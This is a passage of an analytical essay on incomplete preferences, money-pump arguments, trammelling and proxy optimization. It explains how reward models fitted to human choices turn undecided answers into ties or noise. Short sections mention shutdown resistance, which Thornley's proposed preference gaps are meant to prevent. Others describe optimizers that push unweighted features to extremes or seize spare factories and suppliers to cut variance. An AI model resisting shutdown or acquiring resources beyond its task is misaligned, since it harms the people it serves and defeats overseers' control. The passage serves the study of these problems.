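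- At offer 1, refusing could therefore leave them with (9.8, 0), which is worse than (9.9, 0), and could not get them anything they prefer to (9.9, 0). Caution tells them to accept.

They end up with (9.9, 0), although they could have kept (10, 0) by refusing everything. Gustafsson notes that a longer series of the same kind could cost the person a large sum.

In plain words, the premises of *Money-Pump Arguments* are these:

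1. People should predict their later choices and take them into account, at least for situations they can reach without choosing irrationally.
2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
3. A gap survives some slight worsening of at least one of the two options.
4. If a gap survives a slight worsening of one option, it also survives some slight worsening of the other.
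5. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that the person can still reach.
6. It is irrational to give up an option in return for a choice between a worsened version of it and something else, and then to take the worsened version.
7. If a series of choices is irrational but the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
8. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person will in fact choose later.
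9. The series of offers is possible.
10. If certain preferences would force a person to be irrational in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Premises 3 and 4 hold in the running example. Gustafsson accepts that premise 9 is a substantial assumption, because some outcomes may not be able to occur in the required order. For example, if nobody can reverse a change in z, nobody can offer A− to a person at B. But the four offers could still be made, because the series ends as soon as z changes.

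Gustafsson argues that to have a preference is to be disposed to rank two options if one were to compare them, so completeness does not require people to have already considered every pair. A person needs only some way of arriving at a ranking, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. By this standard, the villager of 1700 could have had a preference about genetic privacy without having heard of genomes. But if the ranking would have depended on how an interviewer explained genomes, the villager had no settled way of arriving at one, so the villager's preferences had a gap.

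### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows what writers on AI safety often claim, that any agent that does not act as if it maximizes expected utility is liable to follow a strategy that is worse than another available one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about such strategies, and the Complete Class Theorem, which is, assumes that preferences are complete. That leaves money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions that may be false.

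Thornley shows that people with gaps can protect themselves by never choosing an option that they rank below one they have already turned down. Someone who has given up A for B will then refuse A−. In the series of four offers, someone who has refused (10, 10) will also refuse (9.9, 10). Refusing offer 3 therefore no longer risks a loss, and caution gives them no reason to accept (9.9, 0) at the start. They will end up with either (10, 0) or (10, 10).

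The policy never requires people to act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming and they can predict their own later choices. Suppose someone gave up A for a choice between B and C, and the policy rules out B because they prefer A to B. This would go against their preferences only if they preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, they would prefer A to both, and would not have given it up if they had looked ahead. People who don't know which trades are coming may still lose, but Thornley attributes that to their ignorance, not their preferences.

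The policy violates premise 5, because it makes the choice between B and A− depend on whether the person once had A. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson seems to assume that people have no memory. Gustafsson answers that once A is gone, having given it up is a sunk cost, and only preferences between the remaining options should guide the choice. But the person has no preference between B and A−, so the policy uses the past only to make a choice that their preferences don't settle.

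Premise 5 therefore matters a great deal to whether gaps are irrational, but much less to whether people with gaps will lose out in practice. For the practical question, it is enough that they can follow the policy and that it never conflicts with what they want.

### What Petersen proved

People can also miss a sure gain. Suppose the person at A is offered B and knows that an offer of A+ = (10.1, 0) will follow if they accept. Maximality lets them refuse B and keep A, although they could have had A+.

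Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule for choosing between whole plans that prevents both kinds of mistake, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the person discards any plan still open to them that they rank below another open plan. They also discard any plan they rank equal to a discarded one, which makes a difference only if their preferences are not transitive. This part of the rule comes from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Petersen adds that, if several plans remain, the person must not choose one they ranked below another remaining plan, or below a plan that was open to them earlier.

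The main theorem for known series of choices is that people who follow the rule can reach exactly the outcomes that Bradley's rule would let them choose if they picked once from everything the series offers. They end up with A or B when the series offers A, B and A−, and with B or A+ when it offers A, B and A+. They never end up with an outcome when they could have had one they prefer.

The theorem requires only that the person's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, so they can be incomplete or even intransitive. A version also holds when chance plays a part, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the person plans to do after it. That condition is unnecessary for people who predict their later choices and work backwards from them. Petersen assumes that there are finitely many plans and that people assign exact probabilities to events. In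 a later article, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, Petersen identifies the most permissive rule of this kind for people whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

The proofs for series with chance events also assume fixed preferences, but someone may form a view of z during the series. Suppose a person moves from A to B, lives with z at 10 and concludes that k is −1. They now value B at 0 and A− at 9.9, so they should pay to go back. Thornley's policy, applied mechanically, would forbid this, because they turned down A and still prefer it to A−. Petersen's rule allows it, because under that rule the past matters only when present preferences permit several plans.

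### Whether people with gaps will commit themselves to filling them

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that gaps tend not to last. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy most and John likes it least. As a pair, they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. They refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy because John objects, and anchovy for pepperoni because David does. If they start with mushroom and get only those two offers, they keep it, though both prefer pepperoni.

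Both can do better with a contract. John agrees to allow some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow some from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose which swaps to allow at random, with the odds set so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

The same contract works for one person in the running example. Suppose the person starts at A and is offered B in 60 cases out of 100, and starts at B and is offered A+ in the other 40. If they move only to options they prefer, they refuse every offer. Now suppose they commit to accepting B two thirds of the times it is offered and A+ every time.

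| Final state | Cases if they refuse every offer | Cases with the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0) | 60 | 20 |
| B = (10, 10) | 40 | 40 |
| A+ = (10.1, 0) | 0 | 40 |

B is as common as before, and 40 cases that would have ended at A now end at A+. Every function in the set ranks this higher, whatever its value of k.

Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any three options in which one is better than another and the third is incomparable with both. Every gap that remains when one option is slightly improved has this form. They conclude that a system with such gaps has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences, and will keep doing so until it acts as if it maximizes a single utility function.

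They acknowledge several weaknesses. Their traders look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and would need changes if the two learned more about the offers over time. They also call it an intuitive presentation of the idea, not a rigorous proof.

In the comments, Thornley objects that the contract is useful only to people who refuse every trade they do not prefer. Thornley suggests a different rule, which excludes a series of trades only if every utility function ranks another available series at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. Someone who follows this rule and knows that A+ will follow B will at least move to B, so they need no contract. Someone who does not know this will not notice the missed gain, so it will not lead them to change their preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer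 who looks ahead might still build a short-sighted system with complete preferences.

Wentworth replies that people who look ahead may still not know which trades they will be offered, and that small diagrams of known choices model the world poorly. Thornley answers that such people can treat a move to B as a lottery over what might follow, and still avoid any plan they rank below another.

The 100 cases suggest that each side is partly right. The person does not need a contract, since they can choose the better plan at the outset, but avoiding waste considerably narrows their choice of plan. If they sometimes refuse B and sometimes refuse A+, they could accept both a little more often, in proportions that keep B equally common, and end up with A+ instead of A in more cases. An efficient plan must therefore accept at least one of the two offers every time it is made. Every such plan is the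 best plan for some definite value of k. For example, always accepting A+ and never accepting B suits someone with a negative k, and the plan in the table suits someone with k = 0. This matches Evren's result for single choices from menus that include every lottery. Under any one efficient plan, a person with a gap therefore acts like someone who has settled what z is worth.

### Trammelling

Trammelling occurs when past choices restrict later ones until a person with gaps acts as if their preferences were complete. Wentworth and Petersen disagree about whether Petersen's rule leads to it. Their exchange began with a question about machines, because Thornley proposes building gaps into a machine's preferences so that it does not resist shutdown, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains. But a gap that designers create on purpose differs from a gap in human preferences.

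Petersen argues that there is no trammelling when people know what choices they will face. They pick one of several acceptable plans and carry it out. Petersen compares them to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule still has no preference for hay and could equally well have gone to the water.

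In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth replies that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". On this view, the person picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if their preferences were complete. Wentworth cares about how the system behaves afterwards, not which other plans it might have picked. Petersen answers that trammelling means a shrinking set of acceptable options, and that the set does not shrink here. Someone who chooses B from a menu of A, A+ and B may still choose A+ when they next face the same menu, which a person who strictly preferred B would not do.

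Petersen and Wentworth mostly use the word for different things. Petersen is right that the person's preferences still have a gap, but as Wentworth says, this may make no difference to what happens, particularly if the person never faces the same menu again.

Trammelling in Petersen's own sense can occur when people face choices they did not foresee. Suppose someone turns down A+ for B and is then unexpectedly offered A. They have no preference between A and B, but they must refuse A because they already turned down A+, which is better than A. Petersen proves that such trammelling never happens if the unforeseen choices contain no new outcomes. If new outcomes appear, the person remains free to choose between options that are incomparable with each other and not worse than any other outcome.

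Petersen also proves a limit on how far trammelling can go. The proof assumes that options fall into separate classes, so that a person can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The limit does not apply to the running example, because the person can compare (10, 0) with both (25, 0) and (25, 10) but cannot compare those two with each other. Petersen's results on unforeseen choices also do not cover series that involve chance.

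### How arbitrary steps can settle an unfamiliar feature

These rules protect people from ending up with something they rank below an alternative. People with no view of z do not rank its levels, so the rules do not prevent changes in z. Suppose that a person starts at (10, 0) and that z can rise to 10 in ten steps, each of which adds 0.01 to welfare. The person has no preference about any of the steps, and they end with (10.1, 10), which they do not rank below (10, 0). Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule both permit the whole series.

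The rules can even make the change harder to reverse. Suppose a country whose citizens have no view on genetic privacy puts everyone's genome in a public register, which neither lowers welfare nor immediately raises it. In the running example, this is the move from (10, 0) to (10, 10). If closing the register would lower welfare by 0.1, it would lead to (9.9, 0), which is worse than where the country started. People who follow Thornley's policy must therefore refuse to close it, although they have no preference between (10, 10) and (9.9, 0). If they had started with the register, they could have chosen to close it despite the loss. As it is, they will reverse this arbitrary step only if doing so doesn't lower welfare, or if they come to prefer closing the register.

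An observer who saw the country open the register and then decline to pay to close it might conclude that its citizens value openness. The citizens might come to think so too. Ariely and colleagues found that people make their later answers consistent with an arbitrary first one, and the country's first choice could have gone either way.

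## What optimization does to a feature given no weight

A machine that gives genetic privacy no weight will open a public genome register whenever this brings even a small gain in something it does give weight to, whereas a country whose citizens have no view on genetic privacy might open one by chance.

Suppose a system maximizes h + wz, where h is ordinary welfare and w is the weight its designers gave to the unfamiliar feature z. With w at −0.5, the system lets z rise from 0 to 10 only if welfare rises by more than 5. With w at −0.01, welfare must rise by more than 0.1. With w at zero, any gain is enough, even a millionth of a unit. A system that maximized only the health of that country's citizens would publish every genome to bring a single cure forward by a day.

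The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short piece for Edge.org, that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

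A feature can also get zero weight when designers do include it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, notes that if nobody can resolve an uncertainty about the objective, maximizing the average objective leads to the same decisions as keeping track of the uncertainty. A system that expects k to be 0 on average and cannot learn more therefore gives z no weight, as a person in the same position would.

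Russell wrote "often" because a system with a modest target may have little reason to disturb anything else. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* gives the example of a system that makes widgets. The system gains from taking over the world's industry if it must make as many as possible, but ordinary efficient methods will do if it must make 15. Output varies by chance, however. If the system's penalty is the squared difference between its output and 15, its expected penalty is the variance of output plus the squared difference between average output and 15. Once the average is right, the system can improve only by reducing the variance, and spare factories and control over suppliers would help with that. A modest target therefore protects the other variables only if the system can hit it reliably without using them.

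### Where the omitted feature ends up

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Their utility goes up whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each state has a cost, which also rises with every attribute, and because resources are limited, only states within the budget are possible. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

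People cannot change the world themselves, so they give a robot a proxy objective that counts some attributes and omits at least one. The robot changes the world gradually, within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers tell the system to maximize the sum of those two. The system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

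Their Theorem 1 says that if optimization converges to some final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that optimization ends in a state where an omitted attribute is still above its lowest level.
2. Lower that attribute slightly. The proxy does not count it, so the proxy's value stays the same. The new state costs less than the old one, which leaves some of the budget unspent.
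3. Cost changes continuously, so the robot can use the savings to raise an attribute that the proxy does count by some small amount.
4. The proxy's value is now higher than in the supposed final state. That state did not maximize the proxy, so optimization cannot have ended there.

The proof does not use people's utility. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) points out that only the proxy has to rise with each feature it counts. The theorem therefore holds whether people value a feature, are indifferent to it or have never thought about it.

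The theorem assumes that more of the feature uses up resources. Sometimes less of it does, as when keeping genomes private slows medical research. We can then measure the feature in the opposite direction, as 10 − z. The theorem implies that 10 − z ends at its lowest level, so z ends at its highest. In both cases, the feature ends up at whichever end of its scale uses fewer resources.

The theorem describes only the final state, not how fast the feature moves or whether anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal".

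### When people end up worse off

To show when people lose, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. For every utility level u, the set of states that are within the budget and give people at least u must be closed and bounded, meaning that it contains its own edge and does not extend without limit. This set is defined without regard to the attributes' lowest levels. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction either puts the world over budget or gives people less than u.

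Theorem 2 shows that compactness is necessary and sufficient for any omission to be able to reduce people's utility to any given level. If compactness holds, then for every utility level u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, there is a threshold such that if the attribute can fall below it, optimization eventually brings people's utility down to u or lower. If compactness fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

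The main step resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Among the feasible states that give people at least u, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can increase the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute and raising one that the proxy includes. So the states with the highest proxy values overall must all give people less than u. The theorem needs a low enough floor so that the omitted attribute has room to fall.

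Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some further technical conditions, compactness holds if returns diminish, so that each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility and the amount added tends to zero. Trades that were worthwhile at first then become bad, but the robot keeps making them.

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, because it does not guarantee a loss and it excludes cases where people clearly do lose. His example has two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and a state is achievable if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64.

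A system that maximizes x alone ends with y at zero, where 2ʸ = 1. That leaves 19 for 2ˣ, so x is about 4.25. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether people end up worse off. People who start at (2, 2) gain because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −2, the system would end near (4.3, −2), with a utility of 2.3, and they would lose too.

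Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower bound. Suppose utility can never fall below some level m. Every state that the available resources allow then has utility of at least m, so the set for u = m contains all of them. Since the condition ignores the attributes' lowest levels, that set has no lower bound and is not compact. Yet optimizing a proxy can surely do harm even if things can only get so bad.

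We can rescale x + y so that it always lies between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two states. The system still goes from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0), and people still prefer (3, 3), but compactness now fails. So the condition depends on which numbers represent the ranking as well as on the ranking itself.

### Neth's two conditions

Neth proposes two conditions that depend less on the numbers:

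- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state where people's utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its lowest level now, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its lowest level is worse than the present one.

By Theorem 1, optimization drives every omitted feature to its lowest level. The final state is therefore not the best one available if Minimal Balance holds, and it is worse than the starting state if Actual Balance holds. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance because the best available state is at least as good as the starting state, and under Actual Balance no state that good has an omitted feature at its lowest level.

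In Neth's example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has y at 3.32. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting state. The best state with y at zero is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Compactness does not distinguish these two starting states.

Neth gives the everyday example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Publishing more papers may be worth making each one slightly less significant. But if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it, and the department would have been better off changing nothing.

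Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. This is less convincing for an unfamiliar feature. The department's staff chose how much effort to put into significance, but nobody has ever weighed z against anything. People may have adapted to the level of z they have always lived with, which would be a reason to expect trouble from changing it, but this adaptation would have to be shown for each feature.

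Both conditions concern the end of optimization, but utility can rise along the way before it falls. Suppose a system starts at (2, 2) and uses up the spare budget first. It can raise x to 4 without changing y, since 2⁴ + 2² = 20, and this lifts utility from 4 to 6. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. Lowering y from 2 to 0 raises x by only another quarter of a unit, and utility falls to 4.25.

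*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. But it also shows that for any amount of information, there is a proxy that improves on present conditions if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

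Including every feature in the proxy is not enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. When the possible levels of the attributes are bounded, optimizing such a proxy can lead to any feasible state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, including the one people like least. In the paper's example, a restaurant's system that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

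The same thing happens in Neth's example if the proxy is x + 0.05y. At y = 0, raising y lowers x by about a nineteenth of a unit per unit of y. This is slightly more than the proxy's weight of 0.05 on y, so the system still ends at (4.25, 0). Cross and colleagues stress that they show only that harmful proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

### A value left out and a value never settled

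In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people have a definite utility function that rises with the omitted attribute, so the designers left out something people already value. The model doesn't cover a person who has never settled whether y matters, even though the system treats y the same way in both cases.

Let x be ordinary welfare and y the unfamiliar feature. We can replace Neth's utility x + y with x + ky, where k can be anything from −1 to 1. This table gives the value of each state under three of these functions.

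| State | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (4, 2), after using the spare budget | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Start at (3, 3) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| End at (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The start at (3, 3) is worth 3 + 3k and the end is worth 4.25 whatever k is, so the end is better if k is below about 0.42 and worse if k is above that. The person has no preference between the two, so Actual Balance fails and Neth's argument does not show that they are worse off. If we weight all values of k equally, about 71 percent of the functions rank the end above the start.

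Starting from (2, 2), the person prefers the end state. The start is worth 2 + 2k, which is at most 4, so every function in the set ranks the end higher. Welfare rises by 2.25 while y changes by only 2, and no function gives a unit of y more weight than a unit of welfare. The person therefore gains, even though their view of y is unsettled.

If the system first moves from (2, 2) to (4, 2), welfare rises and y stays the same, so the new state is better under every function. The last stretch, from (4, 2) to (4.25, 0), is better only under functions with k below about 0.12. So the person prefers the end to the start, but has no preference between the end and (4, 2), where the system could have stopped.

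Theorem 2 does not carry over either, because its compactness condition holds for the utility x + ky only when k is positive. When k is zero or negative, y can fall forever without making the state any worse. If y could fall to −20, the system would end near (4.32, −20), which is worth −15.7 if k is 1 and 24.3 if k is −1. Lowering the floor on y makes the utility functions disagree more strongly, but this still does not amount to a loss.

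Where the floor lies still matters. If y can fall to −2, a system that starts at (2, 2) gains 2.3 units of welfare and lowers y by 4. The person no longer prefers the end to the start, and instead has a preferential gap between them. A lower floor can turn a gain into a loss for people who value y, while people who have never settled whether y matters may no longer be able to compare the outcome with what they had.

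As Neth notes, the order of states "need not be complete" for the argument to work. Suppose someone is sure that y is good but unsure how good, so that k could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2. They cannot rank many pairs of states, but they value (3, 3) at 4.5 or more and the end state at 4.25. Actual Balance holds under every function, so the system makes them worse off by their own standards. The argument fails when people have not settled whether y is good at all, or think that it may be good but worth very little.

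The two kinds of omission also need different corrections. If people value y at k = 1 and the proxy leaves it out, the designers have made a mistake about an existing preference. They could discover the mistake by asking people whether they prefer (3, 3) or (4.25, 0), and fix it by adding y to the proxy with a weight of 1. If k is unsettled, people who see both states will prefer neither, and the designers have no weight to copy. A weight of 1 would send the system to (3.32, 3.32), and a weight of zero sends it to (4.25, 0). Maximality permits both of these states, and every state between them that uses the whole budget, because each is best under some function in the set.

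In the unsettled case, the system wrongly treats the move from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) as an improvement. People's preferences permit this move, but they also permit staying at (3, 3) if those are the only two options. A system that maximizes x will always make the move, and it will always choose the end of the permitted range where y is lowest, because welfare is highest there. People did not ask for this outcome. Whether it can harm them if they do not rank it below the old one is a further question.

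### When zero weight does no harm

Zero weight is correct if people are indifferent to the feature z. The system can then drive z to either end of its scale without acting against their preferences.

Leaving out a feature that people value can also be harmless, if the feature is never worth what must be given up to get it. In another of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y, x and y can add up to at most 5, and the proxy counts only y. The system drives x to its lowest level, but each unit of x it gives up allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much. The proxy and people's utility are therefore highest in the same state, wherever the lower limits lie. In the example with the budget of 20, if k is below about 0.05, no amount of y is worth what must be given up for it, so leaving y out does not make people worse off. If the set contained only functions with k below that level, the person's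 preferences would have gaps, but the person would agree with the system about the best state.

A feature is also safe if nothing the system does affects it. If the system can change the feature but doing so neither helps nor hurts its objective, it has no reason to change the feature or to leave it alone. The feature's level may then depend on which solution the system finds first. The pressure in Theorem 1 appears only when changing the feature frees up something the objective values, and a system with more options is more likely to find such a change.

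People with an unsettled view can still approve of the outcome if the gain outweighs the loss under every view they might reasonably form. The move from (2, 2) to (4.25, 0) passes this test. But if k could be as high as 2, (2, 2) would be worth up to 6, and the move would fail. The test is therefore only as reliable as the limits on k, which are a guess when nobody has thought about the feature.

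## How preference data record a gap as a tie or as noise

Designers often estimate the weight on a feature from people's choices instead of setting it themselves. They show people pairs of options, record which one each person picks, and look for an objective that would explain the picks. People with no view of a feature still have to pick one, and the estimation turns their picks into a definite weight.

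### Fitting scores to choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers use preference data to train language models. Human annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, a network that gives each response x a score r(x). They then train the language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

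This requires a formula for the chance that an annotator picks x over y. The most common one, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comes from the Bradley-Terry model:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(x) − r(y). Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being picked. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Because only differences matter, adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

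If A and B have the same score, an improved option A+ is as likely to beat B as to beat A. This is right for people who rank A and B equal but wrong for people with a gap. The formula can't separate the two cases because it must give the same score to any two options that people pick equally often.

Suppose annotators give 100 answers about each pair among A, A+ and B. They cannot rank either A or A+ against B, so their answers split evenly when they have to pick. Between A and A+, 90 answers favour A+.

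| Pair | Share of answers | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A+ won 90 + 50 = 140 comparisons, and the model predicts 76 + 64 = 140. The scores are about 0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A. This ranks A+ above B and B above A, although the annotators showed a preference on only one of the three pairs. A system that maximizes the score will always choose B over A. More answers in the same proportions would make the estimated scores more precise but would not change the ranking.

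Indifferent annotators would also have picked A+ over B 90 times, and the model would have fitted their answers exactly. The poor fit is therefore a warning sign. If the true chance of picking A+ over B were 64 percent, a split as even as 50 to 50 would occur well under 1 percent of the time. But the same pattern would appear if no annotator had a gap and they simply disagreed, with half always favouring A and A+ over B and the other half always favouring B.

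### How the questions set the weight

The ranking in this example depends on which option the questioner chose to improve. Let A be (10, 0) and B be (10, 10), as before, where the first number is welfare, h, and the second is the unfamiliar feature, z. Suppose the reward model scores each state by a weighted sum of h and z.

The best fit puts B's score halfway between the scores of A and A+. If A+ is (10.1, 0), the 10 units of z in B are worth 0.05 of welfare, so k is 0.005. If A+ is (15, 0), annotators with the wide gap described in earlier sections still cannot compare it with B. If they still split evenly, B's score is halfway between those of (10, 0) and (15, 0), so the 10 units of z are worth 2.5 and k is 0.25.

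If the questioner adds the 5 units of welfare to B instead, the best fit gives k = −0.25. A system with k = 0.25 will give up to 2.5 units of welfare to raise z from 0 to 10, and a system with k = −0.25 will give up to the same amount to prevent that increase. The annotators had no view about z in either case.

With a balanced survey, which improves A and B equally often, the fitted weight on z is zero. Suppose the improvement is again 0.1 of welfare, and annotators split evenly when z differs but choose the improved state 90 percent of the time when it doesn't. The model then predicts 70 percent for every comparison with an improved state, halfway between 90 and 50. The annotators appear indifferent to z and less consistent about welfare than they really are. A real reward model has thousands of internal features instead of two, so the weight on z may also depend on how the network generalizes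 from unrelated comparisons.

### Answers other than a pick

Some early designs let people say that they could not compare two options. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgments to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People watched two clips, each a second or two long, and could say that one was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a pick for each clip and left out of the data the pairs that people could not compare.

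Leaving out the comparisons that annotators decline has much the same effect as recording them as ties. If annotators decline every comparison in which z differs, only the preference for A+ over A remains, and it contains no information about z. Christiano and colleagues also used a standard penalty on large weights. In the two-feature model, this penalty would set the weight on z to zero, because no other value would fit the data better. This probably mattered little for their tasks, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, where annotators could see what they were judging.

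*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley-Terry formula to three outcomes, so that annotators can report a tie. A tie is most likely when the two scores are equal and becomes less likely as they move apart. This suits annotators who are indifferent, but if annotators report a tie because they cannot compare the options, fitting the model will still push the two scores together. Including ties improved results in the experiments, but these did not use real human-labelled data with ties, which is expensive and slow to collect.

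Other researchers ask for graded answers, in which people also indicate how much better one option is. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that graded comparisons have outperformed strict binary ones, and that recent work on language models has begun to use ordered ratings. A rating in the middle of such a scale could still mean either a tie or a gap. A person can also have a gap because two strong considerations favor different options, and a single rating of overall strength hides this conflict.

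*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that an annotator may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the reward model receives only the final pick. Asking for a separate rating on each criterion would reveal conflicts between them, but nothing about a feature that nobody has thought to make a criterion.

### What undecided people do when they have to pick

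The worked example assumed that undecided people split evenly. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in *Indecision Modeling*, using hypothetical kidney patients. Participants saw two patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents, and said who should receive the only available kidney. In the first study, each participant answered 15 questions. Of these participants, 62 could also answer "flip a coin", while 60 had to pick a patient.

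Participants who could choose the coin did so in 30 percent of their answers. When they picked a patient instead, they picked the more popular one 89 percent of the time. Participants who had to pick a patient chose the more popular one 83 percent of the time. That figure would have been about 77 percent if undecided people had picked at random, and 89 percent if they had picked like everyone else. It differed from both by too much to be due to chance. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of undecided people's forced picks went to the more popular patient.

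Undecided people can therefore lean towards one option, and a reward model will record the lean as a preference. The study doesn't show whether these people had gaps in their preferences, since some may have been indifferent or may not have wanted responsibility for the decision.

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues wrote down five rules for when a person is undecided and fitted them to individual answers. They kept 106 participants who had used the coin at least once.

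| Rule or comparison model | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Undecided if the options are nearly equal in value | 29 |
| Undecided if both options are good | 22 |
| Undecided if the options differ greatly in value | 11 |
| Undecided if both options are bad | 8 |
| Undecided unless one option is better in every respect | 0 |
| Standard logistic model | 5 |
| Random choice | 1 |
| Small neural network | 30 |

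The neural network ranked first most often, but it seems to have overfitted, since it typically predicted new answers worse than every rule did. Near-equality was the best explanation for only about a quarter of the participants, so treating every undecided answer as a tie would misinterpret many people's answers.

The rule closest to a gap, under which a participant prefers one patient only if that patient is better in every respect, was not the best fit for any participant. This is some evidence that the participants' indecision did not come from conflicting considerations. But the rule is extreme, since someone who follows it could not prefer a patient who is 40 years younger but has one more drink a week. A person who accepts a limited range of exchange rates between age and drinking would be undecided much less often, and McElfresh and colleagues did not test such a rule. They also fitted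 each person's model to only 20 answers.

They then fitted the rules to 132 participants who had to pick, assuming that an undecided person either picks at random or thinks again until reaching a definite answer. The rule based on small differences fitted 26 people best, and the rule based on large differences fitted 31. The two rules also had the same median accuracy on new answers, although they describe opposite reasons for indecision. Forced answers apparently contain little information about why a person was undecided.

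### A rational person who looks like a noisy one

Benavoli and colleagues analyse what a machine will infer from such answers and how it will then treat the person. They consider a rational person with two utility functions, who has a gap whenever the functions rank two options differently. When forced to choose, the person averages the two functions, with weights that vary slightly from one occasion to the next. Their Lemma 4 shows that the person's answers then look like those of someone with a single utility function who makes random mistakes.

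The two functions could be h + z and h − z. Suppose the person gives them equal weight on average, and the weight on each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The effective k then varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The person always picks B+ = (10.1, 10) over B, since both functions rank it higher, but picks B+ over A only 52 percent of the time. The machine models this person as having the utility function h, which gives z no weight, and making frequent mistakes.

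A person who cannot notice small differences, like the buyer who weighs flour by hand, is least reliable when two options are nearly equal in value. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, by contrast, the noise depends on how strongly the two utility functions disagree, and here it grows in proportion to the difference in z. Designers could look for this pattern, but a model that assumes the same noise in every comparison cannot capture it.

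Forced picks can also hide a gap completely. If welfare in the second state is 15, that state is still incomparable with A. But k is almost never below −0.5, so the person will pick (15, 10) over A about 99 percent of the time, and the record will look like a clear preference.

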